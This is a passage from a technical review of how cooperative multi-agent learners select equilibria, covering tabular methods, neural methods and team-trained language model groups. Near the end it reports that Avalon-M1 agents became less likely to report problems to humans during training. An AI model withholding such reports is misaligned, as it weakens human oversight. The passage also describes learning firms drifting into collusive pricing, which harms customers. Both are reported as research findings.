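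In the two-by-two game, the agents are at the optimum 81 per cent of the time with $\tau=1$ and 98 per cent with $\tau=0.5$. With $\tau=0.1$ the share is almost 100 per cent, but an agent at the worse equilibrium tries action 2 only once in about 22,000 revisions. Here too, raising the share of time at the optimum means the agents take longer to leave the worse equilibrium.

An agent needs to know what each of its actions would cost against the others' current actions, including actions it didn't take. The agents also have to revise their actions one at a time. For games with states, Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, credit earlier work with combining log-linear updates and Q-learning to reach near-optimal outcomes in stochastic teams. In these logit-Q dynamics, learned Q-values replace the costs in the formula. An agent has to see the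 others' current actions to look up the Q-value of an alternative action against them.

### Optimal adaptive play

In *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002), Wang and Sandholm proved that agents that see one another's actions can reach the team optimum with probability one in any stochastic team. Their method is called optimal adaptive learning or optimal adaptive play.

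The example, stated in payoffs rather than costs, has three agents with three actions each. Each agent receives 10 if all three choose matching actions, 5 if all three choose different ones, and −20 otherwise. The six combinations that give 5 are strict equilibria, because an agent that deviates alone lowers the payoff to −20.

The method removes these traps by replacing the payoffs. Each agent learns Q-values for joint actions and builds a "virtual game" for each state, where the payoff is 1 for every joint action that looks optimal and 0 for all others. If three agents each choose a different action, they receive 0, so one can switch to match another without losing anything. The third then gains by matching both.

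To play the virtual game, each agent draws a random sample of recent joint actions and usually plays a best reply to it. If the sample is consistent with an optimal joint action that the agents have played recently, the agent repeats its own part of that joint action. This keeps the agents coordinated when some of them have several equally good replies.

The agents receive separate, noisy payoffs, so an agent's estimates of two equally good joint actions may never be exactly equal. Each agent therefore treats every joint action within a tolerance of the best as optimal. The tolerance shrinks to zero, but more slowly than the estimation errors, so eventually all agents have the same virtual game. Each agent still needs a full table of joint actions.

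### One bit per phase

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let agents communicate instead of watching one another. In each exploration phase, every agent picks a deterministic policy at random and follows it with occasional random actions. At the end of the phase, it estimates its payoff $U^i$ and the payoff of its best reply. If the first is lower than the second by more than a tolerance, it broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise, in the simplest version, it broadcasts "content" with probability

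$$\xi^{\,C^i-U^i}$$

where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and $C^i$ is at least the agent's highest possible payoff. The agents randomise independently, so the probability that all of them are content is the product of these terms. Multiplying the terms adds up their exponents, so this probability is highest for the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Each agent counts how often each of its own policies occurred in a phase with unanimous content, and after the search it commits to the one with the highest count.

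In one round of the two-by-two game, stated in payoffs with $C^i=1$ and $\xi=1/2$, each agent receives 1 if both play action 2, and both are certain to be content. If both play action 1, each receives −1 and is content with probability 1/4, so both are content with probability 1/16. In 100 phases, the agents would count about 25 unanimous phases for action 2 and one or two for action 1.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total expected loss compared with the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with the time horizon, apart from a term proportional to the rate of random actions within phases. The proof requires a single best equilibrium, a small enough $\xi$ and sufficiently accurate estimates. In simulations with three agents, three states and three actions, the selected policies came close to the best total payoff. The method reduces communication but still searches every joint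 policy. The simulations had 19,683 of them, and the main version tried each about 50 times over a million phases of 200 or 250 steps.

The bit matters most when the agents' payoffs differ. In a shared-cost game where all agents incur the same cost at every step, they would not need it. Each agent could pick random policies in a series of phases, note the phase with the lowest discounted cost, and return to the policy it used then. All agents would have the same record of costs, so they would all choose the same phase. This would fail if each agent's cost readings contained separate noise, as in Wang and Sandholm's setting.

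### Pareto Actor-Critic

Random search over whole policies is impractical when the policies are neural networks. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) instead changes the policy gradient for "no-conflict" games, in which the same joint policies are best for every agent.

A stag hunt illustrates the problem. Each agent receives 4 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If they differ, the one that plays B receives 3 and the other receives 0. Against a partner that chooses at random, A yields an average of 2 and B an average of 2.5, so an ordinary policy gradient moves both agents towards B.

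Pareto Actor-Critic trains a critic network to estimate the value of every joint action. Each agent then values its own action as if its teammates would respond in the best possible way:

$$\max_{\mathbf{u}^{-i}} Q(x,u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})$$

In the stag hunt this gives 4 for A and 3 for B, whatever the partner actually does. The agents need one another's actions and the full state during training, but afterwards each acts on its own observations.

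This optimism resembles that of distributed Q-learning, but high payoffs that occur by chance distort it less. This is because a critic that takes joint actions as input can average over random payoffs and apply optimism only to teammates' actions.

Christianos and colleagues compared their method, Pareto Actor-Critic, with seven others on the two- and three-agent climbing games and on the penalty game with a penalty of −100. Only Pareto Actor-Critic reached an optimum in all three games. Two ordinary actor-critic methods with centralised critics found an optimum in the penalty game but not in the climbing games. Friend Q-learning, which makes the same optimistic assumption as Pareto Actor-Critic but has no separate policy network, solved both climbing games, but in the penalty game its agents sometimes aimed for different optima and incurred the penalty.

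Pareto Actor-Critic and Friend Q-learning also solved all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two no-conflict games in each of five runs, while independent Q-learning and one of the ordinary actor-critic methods did not consistently solve three of them. Fifteen of the 21 games have only one equilibrium, so only the other six test whether a method selects the best one.

The method also did well on grid tasks that penalise an agent for acting alone. When two agents had to push a boulder together, their average payoff was negative for the first half of training because they kept attempting joint moves that still often failed, but it ended higher than with any other method.

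Its main limitation is having to maximize over teammates' actions. With ten agents and four actions each, the critic would have to evaluate about a million joint actions in every state. Christianos and colleagues therefore also tested a version that approximates the joint value by a sum of terms for single agents and pairs. It ran on StarCraft battles with seven and nine agents, but those battles carry no penalty for failed coordination. In the three-agent climbing game, this version settled on a worse equilibrium, probably because pairwise terms can't represent a payoff that requires three agents to act together.

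Later neural methods, such as optimistic ε-greedy exploration and Zhang and colleagues' risk-seeking learners, have made optimism more limited or adjustable.

### Which equilibrium learning selects in general games

When agents have different payoffs, "best" can mean several things, and the learning rule determines which meaning applies. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study one-shot games that players repeat in long epochs. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomised best reply to it. At the end of an epoch, it may test whether the actions it observed fit its belief. If they don't, it draws a new belief at random. If they do, it may still draw a new one, with probability

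$$\xi^{f_i(U_i)}$$

where $U_i$ is its expected payoff and $f_i$ is an increasing function with positive values. Since $\xi$ is below 1, players with higher payoffs explore less.

Yang and Wu prove that as $\xi$ approaches zero, the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value of $f_i(U_i)$ among the players. The player with the lowest value is the most likely to explore, so it largely determines how long an equilibrium lasts. Suppose two equilibria have payoffs (5, 2) and (3, 3), every $f_i(U_i)$ equals $U_i$, and $\xi$ is 0.01. After a successful test, the second player explores with probability 1 in 10,000 at (5, 2), while each player explores with probability 1 in a million at (3, 3). The players therefore spend most of their time at (3, 3), although (5, 2) has the larger total. Kiremitci and colleagues' method, set to maximise the sum of payoffs,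 would select (5, 2).

All players in a shared-cost game receive the same payoff, so the lowest payoff among them is also the common payoff. If they all use the same $f$, the rule should therefore select an equilibrium at or near the team optimum. If they use different functions, the selection can favour the player that explores most readily. When one player's transformed payoff is the lowest at every equilibrium, the process selects the equilibrium that is best for that player.

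The players in this model see one another's actions. Wang and Wu extend the result to games with states, where players may see only noisy signals of those actions, as long as the signals let them tell different policies apart. They also consider repeated games where players condition their actions on the last $L$ public signals. A longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, because players can always ignore the oldest signal.

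Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, with a price that falls as total output rises. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another's output accurately enough, suitable learning parameters ensure that in every stochastically stable outcome, even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit of any firm in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. No firm is instructed to maximise joint profit, yet customers pay higher prices as a result of the firms' learning.

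## Experiments with neural networks and language models

Large systems store policies in neural networks, because no table could hold every position in a video game or every text a language model might receive. Most convergence theorems assume tables, so they do not apply to these systems. Many of the agents also share one network, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense. The failures seen in the small games also occur in these systems, but they often do not show up on popular benchmarks.

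### Independent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method that takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience and discourages large changes in action probabilities. In independent PPO, each agent runs PPO separately and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Centralised training can use information about the whole team, although each agent later acts only on its own observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), for example, trains a critic network that takes all agents' observations as input.

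Much of the earlier research treated a team payoff as a weak signal for any single agent and added methods for estimating each agent's contribution, often testing them on StarCraft battles. Zarov, Course and colleagues recount in *Avalon-M1* (2026) that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) found that PPO agents trained on the team payoff alone matched those methods on the same battles. The agents in these experiments shared one set of network parameters, so even the "independent" PPO agents did not have separate policies.

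Some of these battles are now too easy to distinguish the methods. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) reports that independent PPO, MAPPO and two other standard methods all won every battle in one scenario of a lightweight version of the StarCraft test. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods succeed by learning simple conventions that bypass observations and memory, and that modern benchmarks may not test whether agents can reason about hidden information and about one another.

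### Good gradients and unlucky samples

When a task penalises an agent for acting alone, policy gradients often lead neural networks to the safe equilibrium, just as they do in the climbing game. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, identify a second cause of failure, which can occur even if each agent's expected gradient points towards the optimum. Their example, in payoffs, is not a shared-cost game, but both agents agree on the best outcome:

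| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 12, 12 | 0, 6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose at random, each receives 6 on average from A and 4 from B, so both should move towards A. Suppose they play four rounds, and agent 1 plays A, B, A, B while agent 2 plays B, A, B, A. Each agent receives 0 whenever it plays A and 6 whenever it plays B, so both move towards B. Each has tried both actions equally often, so neither can detect the error from its own sample. The error arises because the agents never played the same action in the same round. Corrado and Hanna call this joint sampling error.

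If each agent plays each action exactly twice in four rounds, the chance that their actions never match is one in six. Without this restriction, an agent that measures payoffs against the overall average of 5 gets a gradient estimate pointing away from A in 26 per cent of four-round batches. With 100 rounds per batch, this happens in about 1 per cent of batches.

Later batches can correct the effect of a bad one as long as the other agent plays A more than a quarter of the time, because A is then still the better action. If large steps or several bad batches push both agents below that threshold, even exact gradients lead them to the inferior equilibrium at (B, B).

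More data reduces the error, but slowly. Corrado and Hanna instead use a central program to choose the joint actions during data collection, favouring combinations that have occurred too rarely. The agents still learn separate policies and later act without the program. Balancing each agent's actions separately can leave out some combinations. If two agents always pick whichever action they have used too little, and start on different actions, they alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) and never try (A, A) or (B, B).

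Corrado and Hanna tested small matrix games and three grid tasks, with 100 training runs per method. They rescaled the payoffs in some games so that untrained agents' expected gradients pointed towards cooperation. The main tests used MAPPO, which they count as an independent method because its critic does not see the agents' joint actions. Compared with ordinary sampling, the central program raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a simple grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder and 10 in a foraging task. Balancing each agent's actions separately lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world.

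These gains show that random variation in sampling caused a noticeable share of runs to fail, even in games adjusted to remove the usual cause of failure. But learners that must stay independent during training can't use the remedy, and the number of joint actions that the program must balance grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Agents that cannot tell themselves apart

When agents share a network, each gradient step changes all their policies at once. Suppose both agents in the original two-by-two game play action 2 with the same probability $\theta$. The expected cost $1+p+q-4pq$ becomes $1+2\theta-4\theta^2$. Its slope, $2-8\theta$, is the sum of the two agents' separate slopes. A small gradient step therefore still lowers the shared cost, but one agent can no longer play action 2 more often while the other plays it less.

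Sharing a policy does no harm when the agents' actions should match, but it does when they should differ. Suppose the cost is 1 if two agents' actions match and 0 if they differ. If the agents choose the first action with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected cost is $1-p-q+2pq$, which has a saddle point at $p=q=1/2$. Agents with separate policies leave this point after any small disturbance that makes their probabilities differ. With a shared policy, both probabilities equal $\theta$ and the expected cost is $1-2\theta+2\theta^2$. This is lowest at $\theta=1/2$, so the agents can do no better than toss coins.

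Patil and colleagues tested neural networks on this game, known as the XOR game. Six existing methods, including independent PPO and MAPPO, failed every time when each agent took its most probable action, and succeeded half the time when the agents sampled their actions from the learned policy. With three agents that each had to pick a different one of three actions, the success rate was 22 per cent, the same as random choice.

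More generally, suppose exactly $K$ of $N$ agents must act. If each agent acts independently with the same probability $p$, the probability of success is

$$\binom{N}{K}p^K(1-p)^{N-K}$$

which is highest at $p=K/N$. For two of four agents, the best probability is therefore 1/2, and the team succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time. For five of ten it succeeds 24.6 per cent of the time, and for 50 of 100 only 8 per cent.

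Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, use this formula to argue that independent policies cannot represent the behaviour such tasks require. When exactly two of five agents must act, they calculate a success rate of at most 34.6 per cent, but this limit applies only if all the agents act with the same probability. If agents 1 and 2 always act and the others never do, the team always succeeds, and the policies are still independent. More generally, independent policies can carry out any deterministic joint policy when every agent sees the full state.

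Identical agents can also avoid the limit if the shared network receives each agent's number as an input, because it can then learn a different rule for each number. One method in Patil and colleagues' comparison relied on a fixed order of agents in a similar way and solved the XOR game every time.

Private random numbers don't help in a single round unless they are shared, since an agent that randomises its action already uses one. They help if the agents broadcast them. For example, two identical agents can agree that the one with the higher number plays action 1. If each sends $k$ random bits, the numbers differ with probability $1-2^{-k}$, which is 50 per cent for one bit and 99.9 per cent for ten. Patil and colleagues prove that for otherwise identical agents, the best possible success rate in the XOR game equals the probability that all the numbers differ.

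The neural version gives each agent a new random number at every step. Each agent ignores the features of teammates with lower numbers, so agents with the same network process different information. This method solved the two- and three-agent XOR games every time if the agents had trained on the same version of the game. A network trained with two agents and three actions always failed when used to control three agents. With five agents and five actions, training did not converge. In a game of that size, agents choosing at random all pick different actions in only 3.8 per cent of rounds, so they rarely see a success to learn from.

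If the game repeats and the agents have memory, the shared payoff can replace the broadcast. Suppose each of four agents tosses a coin to decide whether to act. If exactly two act, they all see from the payoff that the team succeeded, and each agent repeats its last choice from then on. Otherwise, they all toss again. They succeed after 2.7 rounds on average. Independent learners with separate tables can come to act differently in a similar way, because random exploration leaves different values in each table.

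### Who should act when the signals are private

Even with separate policies, agents are limited by what each can observe. In Gupta and colleagues' main test, each of six agents sees a random number between 0 and 1 that measures its suitability for a job. The team receives 1 if exactly the two most suitable agents act, and −1 otherwise. No agent can tell from its own number whether it is among the top two.

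If each agent acts when its number is above 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9 per cent of the time, the best rate for any common threshold. The existing methods scored between 23.2 and 45 per cent, while Gupta and colleagues' method scored 95.7 per cent. Their method builds a graph with one node for each agent's possible actions, and each node contains information from that agent's observation. The nodes exchange this information before anyone acts, so each agent's choice can depend on all six numbers. When they removed the links between agents, performance fell to roughly that of the independent methods.

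The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of communication. The 45 per cent result fits this reading because the method that produced it also passes messages between agents when they act, although Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to randomness and to signals from centralised training.

A second version adds a penalty of 0.5 when two agents with similar numbers both act. The correct pair still earns at least 0.5 and any other choice earns −1 or less, so the penalty never changes which joint action is best. The existing methods succeeded only 10 to 25 per cent of the time in this version, while the method with communication stayed at about 96 per cent. Some of this drop is reasonable, since agents that can't see each other's numbers should act less often when acting is riskier. But if the penalty applies once to each similar pair, the best common threshold would still succeed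 about 30 per cent of the time. The rest of the drop is probably a learning failure, as in the penalty game.

### New partners

Agents that learn together may reach a good equilibrium that works only among themselves. *NestRL* (2026) calls an equilibrium of a cooperative game a "convention", and calls two conventions incompatible if an agent from one team can't join the other without breaking the solution. In the two-by-two game, one team might settle on action 1 and another on action 2. If the teams then swapped one member each, each new pair would incur a cost of 2 per round, more than either team incurred before.

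Tessera and colleagues found in a case study that agents learned brittle conventions while adapting to one another, and that these conventions failed when the agents had to work with partners that did not adapt. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, report that agents that won every game of the card game Hanabi with their usual partners could win none with new ones.

In LeRoy and Kolb's own experiment, however, replacing a teammate did not lower the team's mean score. Two observers and two drones, each with its own PPO policy, learned to find and catch moving targets. In each test episode, a teammate trained with a different algorithm replaced one of the agents. The team's mean score was 129 with the new teammate and 125 without the replacement. Other agents, trained with a rotating set of partners that used three different algorithms, averaged 175 with the new teammate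 but needed three times as many training steps in total.

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO generalises about as well as the more elaborate training, because they judge the 45-point difference not statistically significant given standard deviations of 154 and 180. But significance also depends on the number of test episodes. With a little over 100 per method, the difference would be significant, if one ignores the variation between training runs. The rotation may therefore have had a real benefit that they missed.

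The experiment is also weak evidence about incompatible conventions. An observer that finds targets is useful to almost any drone, so there may be few competing ways to divide the work. Only one teammate changed at a time. The game also wasn't a shared-cost game, because the agents' payoffs depended on their roles. The experiment shows that independent training doesn't always produce brittle agents, but the Hanabi result and Tessera and colleagues' case study are more relevant where several conventions exist.

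### Language models with a team payoff

Groups of language models have also recently learned from shared payoffs. In *Avalon-M1*, copies of one large model work as an organisation. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains small groups to solve mathematics problems or search for answers. *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains groups for games, planning, coding and mathematics. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) places small models in grid-based video games.

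| Study | Weights | Payoff | What agents see of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues | One set for all agents | Team total, with penalties for faulty tool use and for hiring too few agents | Messages, shared files and records of one another's work |
| Feng and colleagues | Shared in some runs, separate in others | One payoff for the final outcome | Earlier outputs |
| Zhao and colleagues | Shared in some runs, separate in others | Team payoff plus a payoff for each role | Earlier outputs |
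| Mao and Perrault | One frozen model with separate trainable additions | Team total | Parts of the game visible to the agent |

Mao and Perrault's agents come closest to independent learners, because each changes only its own weights, using its own decisions and the team's payoff. The theorems still do not cover them, because they see only part of the state and a central program uses further information to decide which actions to offer them. Zhao and colleagues' agents do not play a pure shared-cost game. In their coding task, for example, the agent that writes tests earns a separate payoff if a known correct program passes its tests.

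The studies use variants of one learning rule, usually called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The team attempts the same task several times. If an attempt earns a payoff $R$, and the group of attempts has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of that attempt is

$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

With a pure team payoff, every action by every agent in an attempt receives the same credit, whether or not it helped. Only repetition over many attempts can separate useful actions from useless ones.

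Zarov and colleagues show that this crude signal can be enough. In their system, one copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which work in parallel under a time limit. After 200 training steps, the average score across 16 benchmarks and four limits on team size (including working alone) had risen from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The eight-hire organisation beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher. The score rose from 23.8 to 39 per cent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, but fell from 48.3 to 41.6 per cent on a coding test.

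More computation explains much of this improvement. Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much text as the whole organisation. On the benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, this recovered about four fifths of the gain. They also ran eight agents that never communicated and had the same model choose among their answers, which averaged within a point of the organisation's score. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed. By their calculation, it took about a third as long as the single agent writing the same amount of text, and just over half as long as the eight separate agents.

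The same organisational setup lowered two other models' scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks, which suggests that training helped Avalon-M1 to use it. But those models may have scored lower because they were unfamiliar with the tools. Zarov and colleagues did not use the same amount of computation to train a model only for single-agent work, so the benefit of team training itself remains uncertain.

A team payoff also gives agents no reason to do useful things it does not measure. Avalon-M1's training did not reward reports to people outside the organisation. The agents almost always refused harmful actions throughout training, but in two of three test scenarios they became persistently less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the lack of reward caused the decline but did not test this.

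### Separate weights can help or hurt

Separate weights let agents specialise but can make training less stable. In Feng and colleagues' search system, a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it and a third agent writes the answer. Plain GRPO normalises the rewards of all three with the same mean and standard deviation, although they are active at different times.

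Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3. If the search agent acts nine times in the successful attempt and once in each of the others, half its actions belong to a success. If $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over agent $k$'s own actions, the average squared size of its gradient is multiplied by approximately

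$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{0.25+0.16}{0.09}\approx 4.6$$

Feng and colleagues remove this factor by using $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ in each agent's advantage formula. This change also suits independent learners better than the original rule, because an agent needs only the payoffs of attempts it took part in.

The effect was largest for a seven-billion-parameter model with separate weights for each agent. Under plain GRPO, the team learned to avoid the search agent altogether, and its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 28 per cent. With separate averages, the team scored 43.8 per cent, slightly more than the 42.1 per cent scored by a single agent trained with GRPO. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure under plain GRPO to excessively large gradients. The result resembles the safe equilibria of the small games, in which agents give up an action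 that helps only if their teammates respond well.

Once training was stable, separate weights did not consistently outperform shared ones. On mathematics problems, a four-billion-parameter model scored 61.1 per cent with separate weights and 59 per cent with shared ones, while an eight-billion-parameter model scored 60.7 and 62.3 per cent respectively. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the better choice depends on the task.

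In Mao and Perrault's games, the choice between separate and shared weights mattered much more when the agents needed different roles. In one game, seven agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, but only eating apples added to the team's payoff. With separate weights, they collected 93 apples per episode on average, and some agents specialised in cleaning and others in eating. With one shared set of trainable weights, they collected 0.1. In another apple-gathering game, where the agents could all do the same job, they averaged 96 with separate weights and 90 with shared weights.

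Each shared-weight agent received its own number and position as input, so the shared network could in principle have assigned the agents different roles, as Avalon-M1 does through instructions. Mao and Perrault blame training, in which improvements for cleaners and eaters push the same weights in opposite directions. They trained each version only once, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### High payoffs without coordination

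A team of agents can score well without cooperating. Mao and Perrault show this with two versions of a cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. In the first, each agent can reach everything it needs. The trained team delivered 6.8 soups per episode, but one agent did most of the work, while its partner chose to wait in 72 per cent of its decisions. They never passed each other an item. When each trained agent played alone, one delivered four soups and the other two.

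In the second version, one agent can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots and the serving window, so they have to pass items across a counter. The trained team delivered 7.6 soups on average and each agent alone delivered none, so here the payoff does show that the agents coordinated.

The opposite error is also possible. In the apple-gathering game, where a patch of apples dies if the agents eat its last apple, the harvest alone revealed little of what training changed. In one evaluation, training raised the harvest only from 77 to 98 apples, but the untrained agents had destroyed all six patches about halfway through the episode, whereas the trained agents still had about 2.5 patches at the end.

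Removing an agent's partner is therefore a useful way to check whether a benchmark tests coordination. Mathematics problems fail this check because one model can solve many of them alone, and the first cooking game fails it too. The boulder task and the XOR game pass because both agents must choose compatible actions to succeed.

Agents that need a partner may still depend on one particular partner. Researchers have to combine agents from separate training runs to detect this. Neither check shows whether the team has found its best equilibrium. The agents that pass ingredients across the counter coordinate, but their 7.6 deliveries could be far from the team optimum.
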